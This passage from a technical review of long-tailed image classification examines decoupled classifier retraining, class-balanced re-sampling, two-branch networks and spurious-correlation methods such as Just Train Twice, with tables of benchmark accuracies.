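
| Last layer | Original | NCM | cRT | τ-normalization | LWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 45.7 | 40.4 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 40.6 |
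| Medium-shot | 27.3 | 37.1 | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.1 |
| Few-shot | 8.2 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 31.8 | 28.6 |
| All | 30.2 | 36.4 | 36.7 | 37.9 | 37.6 |

τ-normalization, the best method overall, also lost the most on many-shot classes, 7.9 points, but it gained 13.4 points on medium-shot classes. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how common each class is where the classifier will be used. If we ignore the few-shot classes, which would supply few of the images, it does so only if many-shot classes make up less than about 63 percent of the images.

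τ also has to be chosen with some care. On ImageNet-LT, choosing it on the training images gave the same value as choosing it on validation images. On Places-LT, the validation images gave τ = 0.8 and the training images gave 0.6, which lowered accuracy by half a point. Learning τ by gradient descent lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

### The three-by-three grid

In *BBN*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-32, a small network for 32-by-32-pixel images, on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50. They trained it once each with ordinary training, class-balanced re-sampling and inverse-frequency re-weighting. They then froze each backbone and fitted a new last layer to it with each of the three methods.

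With every backbone, a re-sampled or re-weighted last layer gave a lower error rate than an ordinary one. The backbone from ordinary training gave lower error rates than the other two, however the last layer was fitted. The lowest error rate in the nine-cell grid came from combining features from ordinary training with a re-sampled last layer, as cRT does.

Their paper also compares the three backbones after refitting a classifier on each in the same way. Test error was 58.6 percent with features from ordinary training, 63.2 percent with features from re-weighting and 63.7 percent with features from re-sampling. This gap of about five points is the clearest numerical evidence in either 2019 paper that re-balancing harms features.

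However, refitting the last layer raised the ordinary network's error by 2.4 points from the 56.2 percent in the paper's main results, whereas a balanced refit should have lowered it. Either the refit used the long-tailed data without rebalancing or its settings were poor. The five-point gap between the backbones was therefore measured with last layers that were not the best available for any of them.

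Re-weighting draws every image equally often, yet its features were nearly as poor as those from re-sampling. Repeating tail images is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the damage. Both methods make a few tail images contribute as much to the average update as hundreds of head images.

In a second test, Zhou and colleagues took the backbones trained on CIFAR-100-LT and fitted last layers on them for CIFAR-10-LT, a dataset with different classes. The ordering was the same, with the ordinary backbone again having the lowest error. They also trained backbones on iNaturalist 2017 and fitted last layers for both the 2017 and 2018 editions, with the same result.

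They also measured how tightly each class's features cluster in CIFAR-10-LT, by scaling all vectors to length 1 and averaging the distance between each class's feature vectors and its centre. The distances were larger after re-weighting or re-sampling than after ordinary training, especially for head classes. This fits the view that the backbone learns head classes less thoroughly when it trains on them less. It is harder to reconcile with the ImageNet-LT results, where uniform features had no advantage for many-shot classes. Tight clusters don't guarantee high accuracy, since accuracy also depends on how far apart the clusters are.

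### A network with two branches

Zhou and colleagues built the Bilateral-Branch Network (BBN) to get the benefits of both kinds of training in a single run. Its two branches share all their layers except the last block of the backbone and the last layer. One branch receives uniformly sampled images, and the other receives images from a reversed sampler, which draws each class with probability inversely proportional to its number of images, n_j. With an imbalance ratio of 50, the reversed sampler draws the smallest class 50 times as often as the largest, and each image in the smallest class 2,500 times as often as each image in the largest.

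If f_c and f_r are the feature vectors from the uniform and reversed branches, and W_c and W_r their last layers, the network's scores during training are

z = α W_cᵀ f_c + (1 − α) W_rᵀ f_r

The loss uses the same mixture, with weight α on the label of the uniformly drawn image and 1 − α on the label of the other. Over T_max epochs, α falls as

α = 1 − (T / T_max)²

At the start of training, only the uniform branch has any weight. In a 200-epoch run, the two branches reach equal weight at about epoch 141, and by the end only the reversed branch has any weight. For test images, α is fixed at 0.5.

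With an imbalance ratio of 50, BBN had a test error of 53.0 percent on CIFAR-100-LT, against 56.2 for ordinary training, and 17.8 percent on CIFAR-10-LT, against 25.2. Two separate networks, one trained with uniform sampling and one with reversed sampling, had an error of 19.4 percent on CIFAR-10-LT when combined. Having two models could therefore account for most, but not all, of the gain on that dataset.

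The order of training affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10-LT, the error was 22.7 percent when α rose during training instead of falling, so that re-balancing came first, and 21.6 percent when α stayed at 0.5. When the researchers froze the two branches and refitted their last layers on CIFAR-100-LT, the uniform branch's features were about as good as those from ordinary training (58.9 percent error against 58.6). The reversed branch's features were worse, at 61.1 percent, but better than those of either fully re-balanced network, probably because the branches share most of their layers.

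BBN's two-branch design did not clearly improve on plain two-stage training. On iNaturalist 2018, BBN reached 69.6 percent accuracy with a ResNet-50 and a doubled training schedule. Kang and colleagues reached 69.5 percent by training a ResNet-50 normally for 200 epochs and then rescaling its last layer.

### Classifier re-training since 2021

The benefit of a balanced last layer has held up. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) reran classical cRT with three random seeds per setting in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*. cRT raised overall accuracy from 46.0 to 49.4 percent on ImageNet-LT, from 21.4 to 25.9 on Places-LT, and from 37.3 to 39.6 on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100.

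Their main experiment started from a stronger first stage. They trained the whole network with Balanced Softmax, a loss that makes the same correction as the training version of logit adjustment. Then they froze the backbone and continued training only the last layer on batches with equal classes. The results on ImageNet-LT were:

| Training | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
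| Ordinary | 68.8 | 47.0 | 22.4 | 46.0 |
| Ordinary, then cRT | 65.2 | 50.5 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| Balanced Softmax | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| Balanced Softmax, then refitted last layer | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |

The few-shot scores are not comparable with those of Kang and colleagues. The overall scores equal the plain average of the three bands' scores, so each band here seems to contain a third of the classes, and "few-shot" includes classes with more than 20 images.

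Refitting after Balanced Softmax raised few-shot accuracy by 4.5 to 14.0 points in all eight settings that Terven and colleagues tried, but on ImageNet-LT it lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. They describe this as a trade-off between common and rare classes. A more specific explanation is that the method corrects for class frequency twice, as happens when logit adjustment is combined with class-balanced sampling. The second stage's batches are already class-balanced, but its loss still adds the log-frequencies of the original data. They did not test a version without the second correction, so some of the few-shot gain may come from overshooting the balanced boundary.

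Balanced Softmax alone also outperformed cRT on ordinary features on all four datasets, which is again no evidence that a correction inside the loss harms the features.

How much a refit gains depends heavily on the method. *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared many methods on one set of frozen features, from a network trained on CIFAR-100-LT with strong limits on the size of its parameters. The original last layer reached 48.4 percent accuracy, τ-normalization 53.0, logit adjustment after training 52.5, and a re-weighted loss 54.3. The re-weighted loss raised few-shot accuracy from 14.3 to 37.5 percent and lowered many-shot accuracy from 78.7 to 71.7. Learnable weight scaling, the best of the four corrections on ImageNet-LT in 2019, gained only half a point in this comparison.

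Lu and colleagues also question whether the lengths of the weight vectors are a good measure of bias. Adding the same vector ε to every class's weights changes their lengths but not the predictions, because all the scores for an image shift by the same amount, ε·z. A penalty on large weights removes most of this freedom, which may be why lengths were informative in the 2019 networks. Lu and colleagues instead propose measuring each class's average score on its own images minus its average score on all others. They found that methods with a more even gap across classes tended to be more accurate.

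The belief that uniform sampling is enough for good features has weakened. *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021) uses mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, it found that mixup helps the backbone in the first stage but harms the last layer in the second. So the backbone and the classifier can respond in opposite ways to techniques other than re-sampling. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, the paper's method reached 52.7 percent accuracy, while cRT reached 47.3 percent with half as many first-stage epochs.

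Lin and Yuan (2025), in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning*, changed the first stage more radically. They train the backbone to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to images from other classes. The method also pairs each image with a small fixed number of others from its class, so that pairs from head classes don't dominate. The second stage fine-tunes the network on class-balanced subsets, chosen to keep the head-class images that are hard for the network to classify. They report 51.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet-LT and 74.0 on iNaturalist 2018, compared with 46.7 and 67.7 for τ-normalization.

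They also froze the first-stage backbone and fitted a linear last layer. This scored 47.1 percent on CIFAR-100-LT, 2.9 points above the best rival method that learns features by comparing images. So giving classes more equal influence on feature learning doesn't always harm the features. The 2019 experiments found harm from two specific ways of doing so, repeating tail images and giving their losses more weight.

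Applied work has adopted the two-stage method with little change. *Robust White Blood Cell Classification with Stain-Normalized Decoupled Learning and Ensembling* (2026) trains its features with uniform sampling and an ordinary loss before re-balancing the classifier. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) uses τ-normalization because it performs well and needs no extra training. *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) lists decoupled training among the methods that struggle to give consistent gains when an image can have several labels. An image with a rare label often has common ones too, so sampling it more often also repeats the common labels.

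### Large pretrained backbones

Many classifiers now start from a large pretrained network. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* uses CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions and can classify pictures given only the names of the classes. Before any training on ImageNet-LT, CLIP scored 69.2 percent on its head classes and 67.7 percent on its tail classes, which suggests that the tail classes were not rare in CLIP's own training data.

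The researchers then compared several amounts of further training, all with a logit-adjusted loss:

| Further training on ImageNet-LT | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| Last layer only | 77.6 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
| All parameters | 82.2 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 74.4 |
| A small random selection of parameters | 80.9 | 76.9 | 72.2 | 77.8 |

Training all the parameters instead of only the last layer raised accuracy by 4.6 points on head classes and lowered it by 14.2 on tail classes. On Places-LT, it lowered tail accuracy from 48.2 to 36.2 percent and overall accuracy from 49.4 to 47.2. These figures were obtained by averaging predictions over several altered copies of each test image. Without this averaging, training all the parameters was slightly worse on ImageNet-LT too, at 72.9 percent against 73.5 for training only the last layer.

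The cause was a mismatch between training and test images. Full training separated the classes well, with features of different classes almost at right angles. But it also changed how far apart a tail class's training images lay in feature space, and new images of the same class no longer followed that pattern. The model therefore underestimated how typical a new tail image was of its class. This breaks an assumption behind logit adjustment, so the adjusted loss can't repair it.

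The long-tailed data caused the harm here, without any re-sampling. Kang and colleagues found that uniform sampling worked best when a network had to learn its features from scratch on ImageNet-LT. A pretrained backbone already has good tail features, which further training can damage. Freezing the backbone protects them, but updating between 0.1 and 2 percent of the parameters did better because it adapted the features to the head classes without distorting the tail. On iNaturalist 2018, where CLIP alone distinguishes species poorly, the study's own light training method reached 79.1 percent accuracy.

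The first claim also holds for these backbones. With light training and an ordinary loss, tail accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 33.7 percent. Switching to the logit-adjusted loss raised it to 61.7 percent and lowered head accuracy from 84.7 to 79.7 percent.

### What a refitted last layer can measure

All of these experiments measure feature quality by the accuracy of a linear layer fitted to the features, which can miss information the features contain. Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1, and a class consists of the images in which the two are equal. The features determine the class exactly, but no linear layer can classify all four combinations correctly. A backbone that encoded tail classes this way would score poorly in a linear refit.

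Kang and colleagues tried deeper classifiers on their frozen features. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy fell from 49.4 percent to 48.0 with one extra layer and 47.7 with two. On iNaturalist, it fell from 68.2 percent to 61.2 with one extra layer and 62.8 with two. They concluded that the backbone had probably already learned what was needed. The deeper classifiers may instead have overfitted, since they had more parameters and the same few tail images to learn from. The experiment gives no evidence that the features contain information only a non-linear classifier could use, but it doesn't rule this out. Such information wouldn't help a network whose last layer is linear anyway.

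A more serious problem is that the refit uses the same images that trained the backbone. Class-balanced sampling repeats the five images of the smallest class many times during that training, so their frozen features may be well separated from everything else while the features of new images are not. A last layer fitted to those five images would then put its boundary in the wrong place, and the backbone would score badly even if the features of new tail images were usable. The refit's accuracy therefore depends on both the information in the features and how well the training images represent new ones after so much repetition.

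Refitting the classifier on images the backbone has never trained on separates the quality of the features from memorization of the training images. Deep feature reweighting does this for spurious features. Among the long-tailed experiments, Zhou and colleagues' transfer from CIFAR-100-LT to CIFAR-10-LT comes closest, because the CIFAR-10 images were new to all three backbones. Ordinary training still did best there, so memorization can't explain all of its advantage.

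With uniformly trained features, the second stage has the opposite difficulty, because it fits the boundary of a tail class to a few frozen vectors that it repeats many times. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (Vigneswaran, Law and colleagues, 2021) generates extra vectors instead. For each tail image, it finds the classes whose average features are closest, combines those averages with the image's own vector, and uses the spread of the neighbouring classes to define a Gaussian. It then draws new vectors from these Gaussians until every class has as many as the largest. The backbone does not change.

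Refitting the classifier can also reveal feature improvements that don't show up in accuracy after joint training. Nam, Jang and Lee (2023), in *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification with Stochastic Representations*, averaged a network's parameters over the later part of training, a technique that usually improves accuracy. On ImageNet-LT, averaging raised many-shot accuracy from 66.8 to 67.7 percent, left medium-shot accuracy unchanged and lowered few-shot accuracy. After cRT on both networks, the averaged one was more accurate in all three bands, by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Averaging had improved the features, but the biased last layer had kept this from raising accuracy on medium-shot and few-shot classes.

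Small differences between backbones also need caution, because a refit that happens to suit one backbone could produce them by itself. Lu and colleagues' refitting methods differed by almost six points on a single set of features, more than the five-point gap between Zhou and colleagues' backbones. The agreement among cRT, NCM and τ-normalization in Kang and colleagues' experiments is stronger evidence that class-balanced sampling harmed the features, since the three fit the last layer in very different ways.

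Retraining the last layer recovers part of the tail-class information that the original layer wasted, but it can't supply features the backbone didn't learn from five training images. After cRT on ImageNet-LT, few-shot accuracy was 27.0 percent and many-shot accuracy was 61.5 percent, on a test set with equal numbers of images per class. *Rectifying Soft-Label Entangled Bias in Long-Tailed Dataset Distillation* (2025) is therefore too generous when it infers from the success of decoupled training that a backbone trained on long-tailed data keeps sufficient capacity to extract tail-class information.

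## Experiments that compare sampling rules from the start of training

Most people who re-balance a dataset train the whole network with one sampling rule from the first epoch. The results of doing this conflict. Class-balanced sampling has raised accuracy by 35 points on one dataset and lowered it by 5 on another. The conflict is easier to understand if we split each result into two parts, using the A(f, c) notation again, with f the rule for the features and c the rule for the last layer:

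last-layer gain = A(uniform, balanced) − A(uniform, uniform)

feature effect = A(balanced, balanced) − A(uniform, balanced)

These add up to the difference between the two joint-training scores, so a large last-layer gain can hide a negative feature effect.

### Early results with oversampling

In 2017 the most common remedy for imbalance was oversampling, which repeats images of rare classes until all classes are the same size. In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) compared seven remedies on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Oversampling did best in almost every test on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It did not widen the gap between training and test accuracy, so they concluded that oversampling does not make convolutional networks overfit.

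Even the rarest classes in the CIFAR-10 experiments had at least 100 images, because the imbalance ratio went no higher than 50. The smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT has 5. On MNIST, oversampling still helped when the rare classes had a single image each, but MNIST digits sit on a blank background, so a network has little else to learn from the images.

On ImageNet, oversampling did slightly worse than ordinary training. With 900 of the 1,000 classes cut to 10 images each, three runs of ordinary training scored 90.7, 90.5 and 90.1, and three with oversampling scored 88.4, 88.4 and 88.2. Runs within each method differed by less than a point. Buda and colleagues warned that differences of 1 to 2 points might be chance because repeated runs could differ by more than 4 points, but that larger spread came from undersampling, which discards images of common classes.

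These scores are areas under the ROC curve, which measure how reliably a class's score is higher for its own images than for others. Adding a constant to one class's score barely changes this area, so the measure leaves out most of the last-layer gain. The 2-point deficit on ImageNet is therefore early evidence that re-sampling weakens the features.

Re-sampling from the start of training also gave discouraging results in later tests on small photographs. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, tested it at an imbalance ratio of 100. Test error was 29.5 percent on CIFAR-10-LT, against 29.6 for ordinary training, and 66.6 percent on CIFAR-100-LT, against 61.7. In a similar comparison on CINIC-10, another ten-class image set, *Remix* (2020) reports that re-sampling trailed ordinary training by 1.1 to 2.7 points at every imbalance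 ratio from 10 to 200. Both papers used a slightly milder rule than full class balancing.

Re-sampling did help with text. When Cao and colleagues removed 90 percent of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews, re-sampling cut the average error across the two classes from 36.8 to 26.5 percent. The rare class still had far more than a handful of examples.

Cao and colleagues also found that networks with similar joint scores can have features of different quality. Before the learning rate dropped, the ordinary network's error on balanced test data was equal to or slightly higher than that of the re-sampled and re-weighted networks. But when they fitted linear classifiers to each network's features on a large balanced dataset, the ordinary features did best. They therefore proposed training normally until the last drop in the learning rate and re-balancing only after that. On iNaturalist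 2018, delaying re-weighting gave an error of 36.3 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for ordinary training.

### Opposite results on four datasets

In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), Shi, Wei and colleagues tested class-balanced sampling on four long-tailed datasets. Two were MNIST-LT and Fashion-LT, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. The others were CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT. All but ImageNet-LT had an imbalance ratio of 100. They also ran cRT on each dataset, so the last two columns here follow directly from their accuracies (in percent):

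| Dataset | Uniform | cRT | Class-balanced | Last-layer gain | Feature effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-LT | 65.8 | 82.5 | 90.8 | +16.7 | +8.3 |
| Fashion-LT | 45.6 | 60.3 | 80.5 | +14.7 | +20.2 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 39.1 | 41.6 | 34.1 | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| ImageNet-LT | 35.0 | 41.9 | 37.6 | +6.9 | −4.3 |

The last layer gained on all four datasets. The feature effect was positive on the digits and clothes and negative on both sets of photographs, ImageNet-LT and CIFAR-100-LT. Class-balanced sampling beat uniform sampling on ImageNet-LT but lost to it on CIFAR-100-LT, because the last layer had more to gain on ImageNet-LT. Kang and colleagues' joint-training scores on ImageNet-LT, with a much larger network, split in nearly the same way, into a last-layer gain of 5.1 points and a feature effect of −4.4.

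On CIFAR-100-LT, class-balanced sampling did the most damage to the few-shot classes, whose images it repeats most. Few-shot accuracy was 16.5 percent with cRT and 6.2 percent with class-balanced sampling throughout training, while many-shot accuracy fell only from 63.0 to 59.5 percent. On MNIST-LT, class-balanced sampling raised few-shot accuracy from 0 percent with ordinary training to 77.7 percent and barely changed many-shot accuracy.

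Re-sampling may have improved the features partly because of how Shi and colleagues trained the smaller networks. They reduced the features to two numbers per image to plot them, which leaves little room to separate ten classes. Under uniform sampling, the head classes take up most of that room. Training also lasted only 8 epochs, against 200 on CIFAR-100-LT. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model, re-balancing helps features most early in training, when an ordinary network has not yet learned to separate the rare classes. A wider network trained for longer might show a smaller benefit.

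### How repeated images tie a background to a label

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to context, which is everything in an image except the content that defines its label. In a photograph of a bicycle, the street and the rider are context. MNIST and Fashion images have almost none, while CIFAR and ImageNet photographs have a lot.

The argument is that a tail class has only a few images, and therefore only a few contexts. Class-balanced sampling repeats those images thousands of times, so the network can lower its loss by recognizing the context instead of the object. The backbone then learns to detect these contexts, and the same detectors respond to head-class images that contain similar things. For example, if the few pictures of a rare vehicle include people, the network may also start responding to people in pictures of common vehicles.

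Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate how easily all the images in a small class can match on some property by chance. If a property, such as a person being present, occurs in half of all images regardless of class, the chance that n images of a class all have it or all lack it is 2^(1−n). This is about 1 in 500,000 for 20 images, but 1 in 16 for five. If images have 100 independent properties of this kind, the images in a five-image class will all match on about six of them by chance.

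Images of other classes can show that the rare class's shared background is a coincidence, because half of them have it too. Under uniform sampling, they also vastly outnumber the rare class, so fitting that background hardly lowers the loss. Class-balanced sampling draws the smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT about 20 times as often, so fitting its background lowers the loss about 20 times as much.

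Shi and colleagues looked for this effect with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that raised a class's score. On CIFAR-100-LT, the maps from uniform sampling mostly covered the object, while those from class-balanced sampling often covered other things, including in head-class images. These are a few selected examples, so they illustrate the explanation but are a weak test of it.

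They tested it more directly with coloured digits. They flipped a quarter of the labels in MNIST-LT at random, then coloured the images. Each image in the five head classes got one of ten colours at random, while all images in a given tail class got the same colour. The flipped labels make a digit's shape an unreliable guide to its label, but every image labelled as a given tail class has that class's colour.

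On the plain digits, class-balanced sampling raised tail accuracy without lowering accuracy on the head classes. On the coloured digits, it did worse than both uniform sampling and cRT, for head and tail classes alike.

A rough calculation shows how class balancing strengthens the link between colour and label. Suppose each tail class has its own colour, class sizes shrink by a constant factor, and no labels are flipped. Under uniform sampling, head-class digits in the smallest class's colour outnumber that class by 23 to 1, so colour alone is weak evidence for the rare class. Under class-balanced sampling, the smallest class supplies 10 percent of the draws and head-class digits in its colour supply 5 percent, so the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the rare class. Half of the head-class digits have the colour of some tail class, which may be why head accuracy fell too.

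Class balancing can create a spurious correlation in the training data. In Waterbirds, the link between bird and background is already present in thousands of images before any re-sampling. Collecting more photographs of a tail class would break an accidental link created by balancing, but the link in Waterbirds would remain if the new images were collected in the same way.

The coloured-digit experiment added both colours and flipped labels to the plain digits. Class-balanced sampling repeats mislabelled tail images, which could lower accuracy even without colour. A version with flipped labels and no colours would have separated the two causes.

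A shortage of tail images may also make a network rely on backgrounds without any re-sampling. *OFBD* (2026) attributes poor tail accuracy both to this shortage and to a bias towards backgrounds. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) argues that having too few tail images can lead a network to base its decisions on easy but irrelevant regions. On this view, the accidental link between backgrounds and classes is already in the long-tailed data, and class-balanced sampling strengthens it.

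### Pasting new backgrounds into tail images

If a lack of backgrounds causes the harm, supplying more of them should repair it. Shi and colleagues' remedy, context-shift augmentation, takes them from images of other classes, mostly head classes. The network has one backbone and two last layers. One layer trains on uniformly sampled images and the other on class-balanced samples, and the total loss is the sum of the two layers' losses.

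When the uniform layer gives an image's correct class a probability of at least 0.8, the method computes a Grad-CAM map of the image and inverts it. The result is a mask M, with values near 1 for background pixels and near 0 for the object. The image and its mask go into a small store, which holds one batch's worth. The method then blends each class-balanced training image x with a stored image x′:

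x_new = λM ⊙ x′ + (1 − λM) ⊙ x

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1 that varies the strength of the new background. The label remains that of x. At test time, only the class-balanced layer makes predictions.

On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, class-balanced sampling with pasted backgrounds reached 45.8 percent accuracy, 11.7 points more than class-balanced sampling alone. Accuracy rose as sampling became more balanced when backgrounds were pasted, but fell with ordinary images.

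Removing the store of backgrounds lowered overall accuracy to 41.2 percent. Few-shot accuracy dropped from 18.2 to 10.7 percent and medium-shot accuracy from 49.7 to 41.9, while many-shot accuracy rose slightly. The backgrounds account for 4.6 of the 11.7 points gained. The other 7.1 came from the rest of the design, most plausibly from the uniformly sampled images that also train the shared backbone. This fits the view that the features need the variety of uniform sampling.

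The backgrounds may also help because they make repeated images less alike. Mixup does this too, without separating object from background. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, cRT with mixup scored 45.1 percent on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, slightly below context-shift augmentation. At ratios of 50 and 10 it scored higher, by 1.3 and 0.8 points.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *The Majority Can Help the Minority*, had already combined tail images with head-class backgrounds by cutting a random patch from a tail image and pasting it onto a head-class image. The patch may miss part of the object or include some of its old background. The method reached 43.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. On ImageNet-LT, with 100 epochs of training, it reached 49.1 percent, compared with 49.7 percent for context-shift augmentation.

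On ImageNet-LT with a ResNet-50, context-shift augmentation scored modestly higher than cRT after 90 epochs, at 49.1 percent against 47.3. But cRT remained better on few-shot classes, at 26.1 percent against 24.1.

### Four samplers on CIFAR-100-LT

Yuan (2026) ran a more controlled comparison of sampling rules. For each of three random seeds, all four samplers used the same long-tailed subset of CIFAR-100 and the same initial weights, so differences within a seed mostly reflect the sampler. The network was a ResNet-32 with 0.47 million parameters. The mean accuracies, in percent, were:

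| Sampler | Ratio 10, all | Ratio 50, all | Ratio 100, all | Ratio 100, head | Ratio 100, medium | Ratio 100, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 56.6 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 66.7 | 38.4 | 10.8 |
| Class-balanced | 56.0 | 39.9 | 34.0 | 57.7 | 32.1 | 9.2 |
| Square-root | 56.7 | 43.0 | 38.1 | 63.8 | 36.5 | 10.9 |
| Progressively balanced | 57.6 | 44.1 | 40.0 | 64.9 | 38.6 | 13.5 |

The sampler made little difference at ratio 10, where the smallest class has 49 images. At ratio 100, class-balanced sampling lost 5.7 points overall, close to the 5.0 that Shi and colleagues found. Yuan did not run cRT, but if the last-layer gain was 2.5 points, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment, the feature effect was about −8 points.

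The 9-point loss on head classes also suggests worse features. Any balanced last layer lowers head-class accuracy somewhat, but in Shi and colleagues' experiment cRT lowered it by only 2.8 points.

The evidence that class-balanced sampling harms tail classes is weaker. At ratio 100, class-balanced sampling had lower tail accuracy than uniform sampling with two of the three seeds, by 1.6 and 3.2 points, and the same tail accuracy with the third. At ratio 50, where the smallest class has 9 images, it did slightly better on the tail (14.1 percent against 13.9) but still lost 7.6 points on head classes.

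Progressively balanced sampling was the only rule that clearly improved tail accuracy at ratio 100. It beat uniform sampling there by 2.1, 3.2 and 2.8 points with the three seeds, an average of 2.7. Its gain of 0.3 points in overall accuracy is not reliable, because uniform sampling did better with one seed. Progressive sampling delays most of the repetition until the backbone has learned from a varied mix, much as Cao and colleagues' schedule does. Learning the features without any re-sampling seems to work better still, since Shi and colleagues' cRT reached 41.6 percent overall and 16.5 percent on few-shot classes with the same dataset and a network of the same size.

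Yuan's schedule also makes it hard to say why progressive sampling helped. The learning rate dropped by a factor of 100 at epoch 160, when the sampling mix was already about 80 percent balanced, and tail accuracy pulled away from the uniform baseline afterward. The gain could come from the balanced draws, the lower learning rate, or the combination. Moving the drop while keeping the sampling schedule fixed would tell these apart.

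Yuan reports the best test accuracy over all 200 epochs, which means choosing the network by its test score. Using the last epoch instead lowers the overall scores by at most 0.3 points and leaves an average tail gain of 2.5 points at ratio 100, so this choice hardly matters. It is a bigger limitation that the experiments use only one small network and one artificial dataset, and that they run only three seeds, too few for a useful significance test.

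### Balancing classes when a spurious feature is already present

As with Waterbirds, balancing the classes leaves a spurious correlation in place. Hackstein and Bender showed this on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. They chose 100 images for the rare class so that 90 percent had one value of the hospital feature, compared with 10 percent in the common class. Even with balanced batches, the classifier relied partly on colour saturation, which differed between hospitals. Adding more common-class images raised the average accuracy over the four groups at first, but it had fallen again by the time there were 30 common-class images for each rare one.

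They then tried to correct the shortcuts directly. They altered images until the classifier changed its answer, labelled the altered images with a second classifier, and trained on them. On a task of recognizing smiles in celebrity portraits, with 100 rare-class images and 1,000 common ones, balanced batches raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) only from 77.2 to 77.6, while the correction raised it to 89.6. However, the labelling classifier was trained on better-balanced data, so some of the improvement came from information the other methods lacked.

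LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that class balancing can lose its benefit during long training. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, balancing the classes but not the groups. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which toxic comments mention demographic groups such as women or Muslims more often than other comments do. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under class-balanced sampling fell sharply during training, until it was no better than without balancing. Re-weighting the classes produced a similar drop.

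LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted the smallest group within the rare class, such as blond men in CelebA, because class balancing repeats those few images so often. Alternatively, the effect of balancing may have faded during training, as Byrd and Lipton observed with class weights, which would return accuracy to about the unbalanced network's level. LaBonte and colleagues trained their networks to almost zero training loss, for about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA, and stopping early seemed to prevent the collapse. Since they did not refit the last layer on frozen features, we can't tell from their results whether the features got worse or the last layer lost its correction.

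Discarding images of the common class avoided the collapse on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, the common class contains a small group, the 184 landbirds on water, and cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 images in that group. In CelebA, the rare group is in the rare class, so discarding common-class images removes none of it and raises its share of the data.

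LaBonte and colleagues tested a mixture of the two methods. They discarded enough common-class examples to reduce the imbalance without removing it, then used class-balanced sampling on the rest. The mixture repeats rare examples less often than full re-sampling and keeps more common ones than full discarding. It gave the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, it made the collapse less severe but did worse than discarding alone.

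## Experiments that repeat hard examples to remove a spurious feature

Group-balanced sampling can break the link between bird and background, but only if every image has a background label. Since 2020 researchers have tried to approximate group balancing without those labels. They train one network, sometimes deliberately biasing it, and use its mistakes to decide which images a second network should see more often.

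This works because networks fit bias-conflicting images late when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. A mistake early in training therefore suggests that an image is bias-conflicting, but few mistakes remain after long training.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed a simple version in 2021, called Just Train Twice (JTT). They train a network normally for T epochs and collect the training images it misclassifies, which form the error set E. They then train a second network on a dataset that contains each image in E λ times and every other image once. Its loss is

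λ × (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other images)

They chose the T and λ that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. On Waterbirds, these were T = 60 and λ = 100 for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

To check the error set, they compared it with the group labels of the training images, which JTT does not use. It contained 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land, and these made up 19.1 percent of the set. That implies an error set of about 257 images. Their figures for the other groups give its approximate make-up, and from that the mix that the second network trains on:

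| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of draws, ordinary training | Share of draws, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |

On land backgrounds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds 62:1 before JTT re-samples the data, and waterbirds slightly outnumber landbirds afterward. On water backgrounds, the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds falls from 5.7:1 to about 2:1. JTT therefore removes most of the spurious correlation, but about 85 percent of its draws come from some 257 images. Its effective sample size is about 360 equally weighted images, compared with 650 for exact group balancing.

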